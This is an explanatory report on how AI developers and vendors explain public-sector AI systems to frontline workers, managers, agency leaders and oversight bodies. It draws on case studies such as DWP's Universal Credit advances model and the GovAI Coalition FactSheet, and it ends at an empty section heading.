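# Explaining AI systems to public officials who decide whether to deploy them

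## Who decides whether a public agency uses an AI system

Public agencies use AI systems to rank, predict, sort and write. A child-welfare office scores reports of possible abuse so that staff look at the most worrying ones first. An employment service estimates how likely each job-seeker is to find work. A city puts a chatbot on its website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Someone in government has to approve each system, usually someone who did not build it and could not examine how it works. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the system's developer explains.

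A go/no-go decision is a decision to start, buy, pilot, deploy, extend or stop an AI system. It is contested when people inside or outside the agency openly disagree about it.

How much a developer can explain depends partly on the technology. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types. Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Glass-box models learn their rules from past records, and experts can read those rules. Black-box models learn rules that even experts cannot read. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, learn from broad data before anyone adapts them to a government task. This type includes most of what people call generative AI. Agentic systems can also take a series of actions on their own.

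The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a glass-box model, meaning that an auditor can look up how much weight each variable carries. New York City's MyCity chatbot ran on general-purpose models from outside companies, and the city had no comparable way to inspect it.

### The levels of an agency

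Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people in three US agencies, from directors down to caseworkers. Neither frontline workers, who deal with the public and would use the system, nor their managers had a part in deciding whether to build or deploy it. Developers asked some frontline managers whether the variables with the most weight in a model looked sensible, so those managers could object but had no power to refuse.

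Frontline workers have more say over what happens to a system's output. The Austrian employment service planned a tool, known as the AMS algorithm, to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. Its counsellors could have overwritten any score as long as they gave a reason, as Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) describe in *Better Together?* Workers can also simply leave a tool alone, and low use during a trial is one of the reasons for dropping a system that Chappidi and Singh (2026) list in *To Build or Not to Build?*

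Agency leaders are the directors and senior managers with power to advance or halt a system. At one agency that Kawakami and colleagues studied, a single director's opposition kept a child-maltreatment risk tool out of use after the agency developed it. Specialists in IT, law, privacy and purchasing work alongside the leaders, and their power varies a great deal. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. Some of the cities required an IT review before any software purchase, while others treated the review as optional advice.

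Oversight bodies above or outside the agency, including councils, committees, ministers and regulators, can approve, question or stop a system. Some cities send every purchasing contract to the city council, while others require no council vote. Courts influence the decision less directly. Some of the leaders and developers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had received legal advice to avoid building a new decision tool, because an opponent in a lawsuit might use its output.

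Cheap tools can reverse this order. In some of the seven cities, an employee could sign up for a free AI service, or buy a low-cost subscription with a government purchasing card, without telling anyone. A caseworker who has no say in whether the agency uses a risk score may be the only person who decides whether to use a chatbot.

### Who builds the system

An in-house team has access to the agency's records, can inspect its own model and can ask caseworkers what an entry in a file means. It may still misjudge the daily work that the tool will add to. Part of its interest in approval comes from the agency, because a working tool can help the agency meet official targets, including federal ones. Those targets may differ from what the families or job-seekers want.

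Outside researchers, often at universities, know the method well but know less about the agency's routines. They usually want to publish, and approval gives them data and a real deployment to write about. They can be hard to distinguish from an in-house team. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists Allegheny County as the developer of its screening tool, although Rhema Vaithianathan and other academics built the model for the county.

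In the United States, agencies usually buy AI systems from a vendor, which is a private company. Five of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had no capacity to build AI themselves. The vendor knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, and the agency learns only as much of this as the vendor will share. If the system is approved, the vendor gets the contract and sometimes the agency's data, which it can use to improve its products.

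A vendor may not fully understand a product that uses a general-purpose model. A company that sells a chatbot to a city may have built it on another firm's model, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that each firm in such a chain controls only part of the result. If the chatbot gives discriminatory answers, the cause may lie in the original training data, the model's design or the instructions the seller wrote, and it is hard for anyone to tell which.

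### When the decision comes up

At the idea stage, the agency decides what problem to work on and whether AI suits it. This stage seems to have little formal procedure. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners from various industries, and most of those who described a dropped project reported no set process for deciding whether to continue it.

If an agency does not build the system itself, the next step is to buy it. A city that runs a full tender publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign that contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so they committed to it before trying it on their own cases. An agency can also get AI without deciding to buy it, when a vendor adds AI features to software the agency already has.

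A pilot is a limited trial on real cases before a decision on full deployment. Deployment makes the system part of ordinary work. Austria's AMS algorithm never reached full deployment. A private company developed it from 2015 until 2021, when the project went on hold over privacy objections.

Extension means renewing a contract, adding offices or putting the system to a new use. Refusing is harder by this point. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that it was difficult to leave a vendor, or to switch off AI features in software the city could not do without.

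The last stage is withdrawal, which *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) treats as a decision from above, made by a system's owners, buyers or governing bodies, usually after calls from below. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 publicly documented cases from all sectors in which an organisation gave up an AI system. In 85% of them the system was already in use; only 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% at the pilot. These figures probably understate early refusals by a wide margin, because the cases come from a database of public incidents and a project dropped in a meeting rarely makes the news. A withdrawal may be temporary. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

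### The vocabulary of errors

People who argue about a predictive system soon start discussing its mistakes. Suppose a model flags a family reported to a child-welfare office when it predicts that a child is in danger. Each prediction has one of four outcomes.

| | Child in danger | Child not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the family | True positive: a correct alarm | False positive: a false alarm |
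| Model does not flag the family | False negative: a missed case | True negative: correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the feature the model looks for, here the share of reported families with a child in danger. Recall is the share of those cases that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the feature. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the feature that the model flags.

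Officials can easily confuse the last two measures, since both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged families that are in danger, while the false positive rate is the share of safe families that are flagged. A model can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision when danger is rare, because even a small share of the many safe families can outnumber the endangered ones.

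For the same reason, a model may behave differently when it is used in a new place. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before trial and draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as it was in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

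An agency can also trade one error for another by changing the score at which the model raises a flag. If the agency lowers that score, it will miss fewer endangered children but burden more safe families. A chatbot that writes free text has no such threshold, so testers have to read and judge its answers.

### What people disagree about

Some disputes are about the factual question of whether the system works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complained that policymakers and the press often skip this question and go straight to ethics. Epic, a large US health-technology company, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study measured 0.63. The MyCity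 chatbot failed more visibly, telling business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Better evidence can in principle settle these disputes if someone gathers it before the decision.

Other disputes are about values, especially who should bear the harm from a system's errors. Two officials may accept the same test results and still disagree because one worries more about missing a child in danger and the other about investigating a family needlessly. A fraud-detection algorithm that the Netherlands deployed in 2013 led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and the cabinet eventually resigned.

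An agency also makes a value judgment when it decides how to turn scores into services. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple schemes. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, while weighted allocation gives each category a fixed share. If a city has 100 housing places, with 80 people in its highest-need category and 60 in the next, strict ranking houses all 80 and gives the other 60 a one-in-three chance. If the city then loses 20 places, it still houses all 80 but has no places left for the other 60. A weighted scheme would keep some places for the second category but turn away some people in greater need.

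Moon and Guha also show that under strict ranking, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as places become scarcer. This can happen even if everyone within a category has the same chance, because groups are spread unevenly across the categories. A more accurate model would not remove the need to choose between the two schemes.

The deepest disputes are about whether anyone should predict a given outcome at all. Wang and colleagues address systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide something about that person based on the prediction. They presume such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. One flaw is that the model predicts a stand-in for the outcome officials care about. The Allegheny tool is meant to predict maltreatment, but it predicts placement in foster care or repeated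 referrals within two years, which are actions by officials and callers. Another flaw is that a correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision. Setting higher bail for people predicted to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.

Defenders reply that the alternative, human judgement, also has errors and biases. One developer told Kawakami and colleagues that staff decisions are already a kind of algorithm. This reply is persuasive when the agency has to choose somehow, as when it must screen an abuse report, but less so when it could offer help to everyone or leave people alone. The argument of Wang and colleagues also does not apply to every government system. A chatbot that explains licensing rules, for example, does not predict anything about a person's life.

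Real cases mix these disputes, and many systems are stopped for more ordinary reasons. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of Chappidi and Singh's 91 public cases. Their survey of practitioners found another 17 projects that organisations had dropped or, in the respondents' view, should have dropped. Three of those involved ethical concerns, while 14 involved development problems such as poor data or weak performance. The comparison is rough, because the survey is small and the public database exists to record harms, but it suggests that disputes inside an organisation may be quite different from those that reach the newspapers.

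### Explaining a model and explaining a system

A model explanation describes why a model gave a particular output, or which inputs most influenced it. For the AMS algorithm, an example might be that a job-seeker's score is low mainly because of her age and the gaps in her work history. A system explanation covers the system's purpose, data, performance, use in daily work and effects on people. For the same tool, it would include the facts that a private company built it for the employment service from historical records, that it produces a short-term and a long-term score, and that counsellors use the scores when choosing support measures and may overrule them. It would also cover how often the scores are wrong and for whom.

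*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision, from process-based ones, which show how an organisation designed and governs the system.

Officials deciding whether to deploy an AI system need an explanation of the system as a whole. Knowing why one job-seeker got a low score does not tell a director how many others the tool misjudges or what counsellors will do with the result. *Information That Matters* (2024) collects the questions that participants asked about two automated decision systems. Many concern matters outside the model, such as who is responsible for the deployment, how staff operate the system and where the training data came from. Preece, Ashelford and colleagues (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*,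 note that counts of true and false positives describe the model's performance, and that its effect on the organisation is a separate question.

Developers still use model explanations to find faults, and managers use them to justify outputs, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). Explanations can also expose an input that an official would never accept, such as nationality, which the AMS algorithm took into account. But Schmude and colleagues observe that the established techniques for producing them suit experts and require technical knowledge. Explanations of black-box models are approximations, and a chatbot's account of its own answer may not match the process that produced it. An agency leader who cannot get a reliable model explanation can still ask for test results, a description of how staff will use the system and the name of the person who is responsible for it.

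## What developers explain to each level

Few officials need every part of a system explanation in the same detail. A caseworker assessing an applicant needs to know whether she may ignore the system's score. The director who pays for the system needs to know what it costs and whether it is lawful. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the regulator ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, divides explanations into six types.

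| Type | What it covers | A question an official might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for an output, in plain language | Why did the system flag this application? |
| Responsibility | Who builds and runs the system, and who reviews its decisions | Who puts it right when it is wrong? |
| Data | What data the developers used, and what data goes into a decision | Where did the records come from? |
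| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether people receive equal treatment | Does it wrongly flag some groups more often? |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How many cases does it miss? |
| Impact | Effects on individuals and on society | What happens to someone it wrongly flags? |

The guidance is mainly about explaining decisions to the people they affect, but its six types of explanation also suit an official who has to judge a whole system. The ICO put the guidance under review when the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so parts of it may change.

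ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, a later chapter of the same guidance, describes what different staff should receive. People who use the system need training and tools to interpret its outputs. Senior managers and compliance teams should get assurances from the product manager, along with a high-level understanding of the system. Outside auditors need all the documentation and the testing behind it. An assurance is a fairly weak basis for a go/no-go decision, because a director learns from it that a colleague is satisfied with the system but not what the colleague found.

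### Who has received explanations so far

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, about machine-learning projects in five countries outside the United States. The interviewees had two reasons for making their systems transparent.

Developers explained their models partly to win support. At one tax agency, colleagues were more willing to back a model when the analytics lead showed them its logic. That agency and another had the skills to build neural networks but often chose simpler models for this reason. A contractor who scored gang members for a police force's work on knife crime cut the model's variables from 18,000 to eight so that people could see how it worked.

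The other reason was to improve decisions. In a national policing project, local intelligence officers reviewed maps of predicted crime before patrols used them. An officer might know that the local government had just changed the locks on a building, making burglary there less likely.

Explaining a system to win officials' support can conflict with explaining it to improve their decisions, because an explanation that improves their decisions may lead them to reject the system.

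Three years later, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reported on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations, including companies, universities and non-profits. It covered techniques that explain a single prediction, for example by scoring how much each input contributed to it. The main users were the engineers who trained the models, and they used the techniques to find faults. Executives encouraged explanations, but in some organisations this became a formality. None of the interviewees reported deploying a technique that explains a model as a whole, although that kind of explanation is closer to what an official approving the model would want.

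*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects to set out what different people need from a model explanation. Developers need to debug the model, and policymakers need to judge whether its workings are reasonable. Frontline workers have to decide whether and how to act on a prediction, and the people affected may want to challenge it. The wording also matters, because a senior police officer can make sense of "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" as a risk factor, but not of "positive first principal component of arrest data".

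Amarasinghe and colleagues call policymakers' use of explanations "trust and adoption". This label combines Veale's two purposes, which are distinct because an official sometimes needs an explanation that lowers her trust.

For the master's thesis *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and domain experts at two Dutch national agencies. All the respondents agreed that nobody used explanation methods for managers. The managers still asked about a model's likely impact, its biases and the source of its data, but most saw little need to know exactly how it worked.

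In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI and found that 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. The 56 policymakers probably know more about AI than most councillors or agency directors, because they work on AI policy and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts.

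In the survey, builders chose the information they would want when judging a chatbot's answer, and then the information they would want when choosing between AI models. The share who picked at least one item about governance, such as independent audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. This result bears directly on go/no-go decisions because it suggests that the information people need depends on the decision they are making as well as on their job.

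### Frontline workers: reading and overriding an output

A frontline worker has to know what an output means and what to do when it looks wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for lead hazards in homes. If 5% of homes have a hazard, a model that is right about 30% of the homes it picks is far better than random inspection. But the other 70% of its picks have no hazard, and an inspector who does not know this may trust the model too much.

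Reasons for a particular prediction can help the worker spot a bad one. If the model seems to rely on something irrelevant, she can override the prediction. Reasons can also help her choose what support to offer, since a student who may not graduate because of bullying needs something different from one who cannot get to school. However, the factors in a prediction are not necessarily causes, so she still has to find out why the student is at risk.

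Technical explanations often fail at this level. Data scientists at one of the Dutch agencies built a dashboard of SHAP values, scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. They had assumed a scatter plot would help, but the domain experts could not understand it. One expert said people could use the model without understanding it, as they do a car, but still wanted to know what data went into it. A data scientist worried that extra information mostly strengthened what people already believed.

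The worker also needs to know how much freedom she has to depart from the system's output. The lead of a predictive policing project told Veale that officers could look at the top three predictions and go with the one they found most likely. In another policing project, helicopter pilots had to follow the system's directions and disliked doing so. But a modeller at a justice ministry warned that staff may use a system only when it agrees with them. The ICO advises agencies to train staff not to rely too heavily on a system or distrust it too much.

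Some agencies deliberately tell frontline workers very little. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. An advance is money a new claimant can get before the first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a published fairness assessment, employees receive the model's high-risk cases mixed with a randomly chosen control group. They see no risk rating and do not know whether the model picked a given case.

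This protects applicants from an employee who defers to the score. But the employee also cannot notice a pattern in the model's mistakes, so someone else has to look for one.

With generative AI, the worker usually has a text to check. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got something completely different. The participant thought the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

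Developers who introduce such a tool should explain what kinds of mistakes to expect and that staff must check the text against its source. Users seem to want such warnings more when the stakes are high. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 12% of end-users chose usage limits among the most useful information for a low-stakes task, compared with 44% for a health question.

### Managers: workload and mistakes

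A manager has to use the system with limited staff time. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental-health outreach programme that could reach only 200 people at a time and a team that could inspect about 300 rental buildings a month. They recommend judging a model by its precision among the cases that staff have time to handle. A model might score well across a city but do poorly on the 300 buildings that inspectors would visit.

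The manager also needs to know who maintains the system and who answers for its mistakes. Rajiv found that neither was clear at the Dutch agencies. Nobody was assigned to maintain the models, which was one obstacle to deploying them. One manager thought fear of blame might keep some experts from using the outputs.

Good routines can be harder to copy than software. A developer on the policing project that used maps told Veale that other precincts sometimes had someone without the right qualifications review the maps. A manager who hears only about the software may not realise that the results depended on a skilled reviewer.

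Managers also oversee the staff who produce a model's data. At one police department, a tip-off led investigators to look for human trafficking at car washes, where they had rarely looked before. Because the department had few other reports of trafficking, its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller told Veale that this kind of feedback loop was hard to explain to people higher up. It may be easier to explain without statistics, by saying that the model had learned where the police had looked.

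Managers should also help choose between missing more cases and raising more false alarms, since they have to deal with the results. Developers often present this as a technical matter. A data scientist in Rajiv's study said that non-technical colleagues lost interest in review meetings about which measure to optimise, even though the choice had a big impact. They would probably respond more if developers described the options in numbers of cases and hours of work.

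### Agency leaders: law, cost and harm

The ICO says an organisation that buys an AI system still has the main responsibility for ensuring it can explain the system's decisions, so an agency leader cannot leave the legal questions to a vendor.

The leader needs to know which groups the developers compared when testing for discrimination, and which they could not. DWP concluded that its advances model raised minimal concerns of discrimination, but it had enough data to test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. DWP added comparisons by nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a couple, but none of these is a protected characteristic in the form DWP measured it. A developer who tells the leader "We found little evidence of discrimination"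 would therefore also need to say what DWP could not test.

Leaders may have to decide whether a model should use sensitive information. The police contractor Veale interviewed would build one version with the sensitive variables and one without, then show the client how much those variables improved performance. This gives the leader a real choice and a record of the decision.

Leaders need to see a system's savings alongside its cost. DWP's model had saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* put the return at about £1.6 million a year at most. The department did not tell reporters whether that exceeded what it had spent, so people outside the department cannot tell whether the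 model pays for itself. The department did argue that its wider improvements had prevented much more fraud indirectly.

The leader also has to know which groups the model's mistakes affect. For each group, DWP compared how often the model referred requests for checking and how often employees then refused them. The model referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and was also more often correct about them. It also referred some other age groups more often, but was less often correct about them. The NAO described non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and over as over-referred.

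DWP's assessment contradicts itself about nationality. One paragraph states that employees refuse referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at the same rate, but another states that the rate is lower for non-UK nationals. If the second is right, the model is worse at identifying fraud among non-UK nationals, and a larger share of the non-UK nationals it refers have done nothing wrong. A leader would need to know which paragraph is right. DWP decided to keep the model running and retrain it.

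Finally, developers should tell the leader how a false alarm affects the person flagged. Among the high-risk requests that DWP employees approved, the median payment came one day later than for requests approved automatically. But the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected people waited for money they needed to pay bills.

### Oversight bodies: public justification

Members of a council or parliament have to justify a system to people who had no part in the decision. They need to know its purpose, the alternatives the agency considered, the results for different groups, the name or post of whoever is responsible, and what the agency is keeping secret and why.

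Officials may disagree about how much openness is enough. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), policymakers considering a proposed AI system for matching homeless people with housing disagreed about its transparency, and some had mixed views. Several compared the system's queue for housing to the line at a deli or supermarket. The comparison makes waiting in turn easy to explain to the public, but it leaves out how a system decides what kind of help each person should get.

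Agencies often have a reason for secrecy. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record with the same title as the fairness assessment, gives the model's purpose, the post of the senior official responsible and the role of human reviewers. DWP withheld the model's design, its development data and how often staff use it, citing the law enforcement section of freedom of information law. Agencies usually worry that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. Most of Veale's interviewees who feared this had not seen it happen. Prison services in Britain and the Netherlands, however, had published the weights of models that predict reoffending.

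An agency can also brief an oversight body in private. Britain's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, the IMA (2026), examined classified information about the advances model but could publish little more than a general assurance that it was satisfied the model did not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. This is compatible with DWP's finding that the model refers non-UK nationals more often, because the risk factors it does use may be more common in their claims. A member of parliament who heard only the assurance might well conclude that the model refers UK and non-UK nationals at the same rate.

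Even a precise question can go unanswered. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). DWP gave none of these figures. It replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and listed its measures against fraud. The advances model refers requests to an employee for review, so the answer may be accurate if a review does not count as an investigation.

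He or a colleague may soon have reason to ask again. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review.

### A worked example: 10,000 benefit applications

DWP's public record does not include its model's precision or recall. A hypothetical case shows how these figures are related and how each level could use them.

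Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit applications, and 500 of them contain an error large enough to change the payment. A model flags 1,000 applications for checking, and 300 of these contain such an error.

| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Recall is 300 out of 500, or 60%. The false positive rate is 700 out of 9,500, or 7.4%. Accuracy, the share of all applications that the model classifies correctly, is 9,100 (300 plus 8,800) out of 10,000, or 91%.

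These measures are easy to mix up. The ICO's list of things to explain about accuracy gives the example of maximising precision to reduce false negatives, but false negatives count against recall. If this agency flagged only the 100 applications with the highest scores, precision would probably rise, but the agency would miss at least 400 of the 500 errors.

Now suppose the applicants belong to two groups.

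| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Applications with an error | 100 | 400 |
| Errors the model flags | 60 | 240 |
| False flags | 250 | 450 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 19.4% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 13.2% | 5.9% |

Errors are equally common in both groups, at 5%, and the model finds the same share of them. But among people whose applications are correct, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be checked as those in group B. This difference is hard to see in the overall rate of 7.4% because group B is four times as large as group A.

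DWP's method would detect this problem. The department divides one group's rate by that of the largest group and treats a result outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model flags 15.5% of group A and 8.6% of group B, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio for the share of flags that are correct is 0.56. The model therefore flags group A more often and is less often correct when it does. The same pattern led DWP to retrain its own model.

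A developer could explain the hypothetical system to the four levels as follows, assuming that each check takes half an hour.

| Audience | What the developer could say |
|---|---|
| Frontline workers | "About seven in ten flagged applications turn out to be correct, so treat a flag as a reason to check. If the documents are in order, clear the flag and note why. The system misses two in five errors, so stay alert with the other applications too." |
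| Managers | "For every 10,000 applications, your team will spend about 500 hours checking 1,000 of them, and 350 of those hours will go on applications with nothing wrong. Another 200 errors will get through. You will need someone to handle complaints and report repeated mistakes to us." |
| Agency leaders | "Checking these 1,000 applications finds about 300 errors, compared with 50 if we picked them at random, and the savings have to cover the cost of the system. Correct applications from group A get flagged more than twice as often as those from group B. We do not know why, and we need legal advice on it before launch." |
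| Oversight bodies | "The system helps staff find more errors with the same number of checks, and a person makes every decision. For every 10,000 applications, 700 people whose applications are correct will face a check, and group A will bear more than its share. The head of benefits is responsible and will publish the error rates for both groups each year." |

Each statement pairs a benefit or an instruction with the mistakes that go with it, because many true sentences about this system would mislead on their own. For example, an official who hears only that "the model is 91% accurate" may not realize that flagging nobody would be 95% accurate. Flagging nobody would be right about all 9,500 correct applications but would find no errors.

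"Six times better than chance" is also true, since 1,000 random checks would find about 50 errors, though staff may not choose cases at random now. An official who hears only this phrase would probably not guess that 70% of the flags are wrong. The claim that DWP's model is about three times as effective as a random sample has the same weakness. It could mean that the model is right in 3% of its referrals and random selection in 1%, or that the figures are 60% and 20%. A manager would plan staff time very differently in the two cases.

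The sentence "only 7.4% of correct applications get flagged" is also accurate, but a listener can easily take it to mean that 7.4% of the flags are wrong. A developer who wanted to reassure an oversight body could truthfully say that the model finds errors equally well in both groups, since recall is 60% in each. But this statement leaves out the false flags, which people in group A would complain about.

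Explanations of single decisions can be selective in the same way. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

Opponents of a system can also mislead with true sentences. They could say, correctly, that seven out of ten people it flags have done nothing wrong. But if the agency dropped the model and checked 1,000 applicants at random, about 950 would have done nothing wrong.

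## What vendors disclose to government buyers

When an agency buys an AI system, the first written account of it usually comes from the vendor. In a full tender, city staff write the questions and vendors answer them in their proposals. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten employees of her city scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations.

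San José, California, asks vendors additional questions about AI only for riskier purchases, according to Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026). When a department submits a purchase request, the city's Digital Privacy Office judges the risk. Low-risk systems get approval without further review. For high-risk systems, the office carries out an impact assessment and the vendor fills in a form called an AI FactSheet. Cybersecurity and privacy staff read the answers, and testing follows. An agency leader probably hears what these specialists concluded and may never see the form.

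### The FactSheet

The form grew out of a problem San José had in 2023. Companies were hesitant to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's page about its history. Other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met that November in what became the coalition. The group published the FactSheet in March 2024. By mid-2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies.

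The FactSheet is based partly on model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour, limitations and appropriate use. It also builds on IBM's FactSheets for AI services, which were modelled on suppliers' declarations of conformity, statements that a product meets certain standards. San José describes its own *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* as heavily inspired by IBM's version. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared the details in the coalition's form to the nutrition facts on food packaging. Because a FactSheet goes from a seller to a possible buyer, the person filling it in has a stronger reason to make the product look good than someone writing a model card, which can be useful to anyone who works with the model.

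The form has 23 questions by the usual count, and vendors answer in their own words. One published version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, covers the following subjects.

| Subject | What the vendor has to describe |
|---|---|
| Use | The system's purpose, settings and intended field, and any local or industry rules that apply |
| Data | The training data, whether the developer obtained it legally, and the data and conditions of any tests |
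| Model | The type of model, its inputs and outputs, how often it changes, and whether the agency can keep the old version |
| Performance | Measures and current results, biases, the conditions in which the system works well or badly, and the errors it can make |
| Explanation | How the system explains its predictions, and who can understand them |
| Safeguards | Data protection, human overrides, independent studies, ways to report problems, and accessibility for disabled people |

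Most of this belongs to a system explanation, and only one question concerns model explanations. A vendor could not fill some of the gaps anyway, such as how the agency's staff will use the system day to day. The form also has no question about a baseline, so a vendor can answer everything without comparing the product to what staff achieve now.

### What vendors wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how vendors and agencies use the form. They interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government, and collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers on four subjects, then settled their differences by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, on which 1 meant minimal disclosure, 2 partial and 3 substantive.

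Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for. Sixteen of the 39 scored 3, the top mark, on intended use and its limits. On training data, seven scored 3, ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. Most also scored 1 on governance, and some left the question about their responsible-AI strategy blank or supplied a broken link.

The answers about training data show what the scores mean. A company selling software that detects objects in city streets scored 1 for writing that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". A chatbot vendor scored 2 for explaining that it trained on pages from its government customers' websites. A company with a writing tool scored 3 for specifying that it trained on a random sample of text from free individual accounts, after removing identifying details. Though clear, this answer would not reassure an agency whose employees sign up for free tools on their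 own, because text they enter could be used for training.

Vendors' disclosures were weakest on performance. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although 18 of those vendors mentioned some measure in general terms. (Elsewhere the paper gives 22 as the number with the lowest score for evaluation.) None of the 39 vendors earned a 3 for its account of performance. Those that gave figures, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", rarely explained the test behind them. None had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products.

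One chatbot vendor reported "precision" of 79.5% against a target of 90%. It defined precision as whether answers are correct and fit the question, so an official who expects the usual statistical meaning would misread the figure.

These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not how well its system works. The two scorers were experts in AI governance, and a purchasing officer would probably learn less from the same answers. The sample could be biased in either direction. These vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other companies may disclose less. But vendors have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, and some might have written more for a city about to sign a contract.

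### Three uses for one form

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute much of the vagueness to disagreement about what the form is for. Their interviewees described three purposes, each supported by both vendors and officials.

Vendors use FactSheets partly to show what a product is worth. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, which works as a marketplace, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Promotional language is common, including a promise to "revolutionize government operations". When asked about performance, several vendors reported business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. That figure is useful to a manager, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports contain mistakes. Some officials were happy with this emphasis, including a city finance specialist who cared about how a product solved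 the problem and had no interest in the programming.

Others wanted to use the form to assess quality, which is also how the coalition first presented it. These officials asked where the training data came from and whether the product would keep learning from the city's records. An answer like "high accuracy" is useless to them unless they know who measured it and on which cases.

The third purpose is to build a working relationship. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor who gave an imperfect answer because they trusted that the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'", and the two sides then worked on the answer together.

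These purposes conflict mainly because the form is public. A company has little reason to list its product's weaknesses in what is effectively an advertisement, but someone assessing quality needs that list. The frank conversation that the privacy specialist described is also easier in private.

### Why vendors withhold detail

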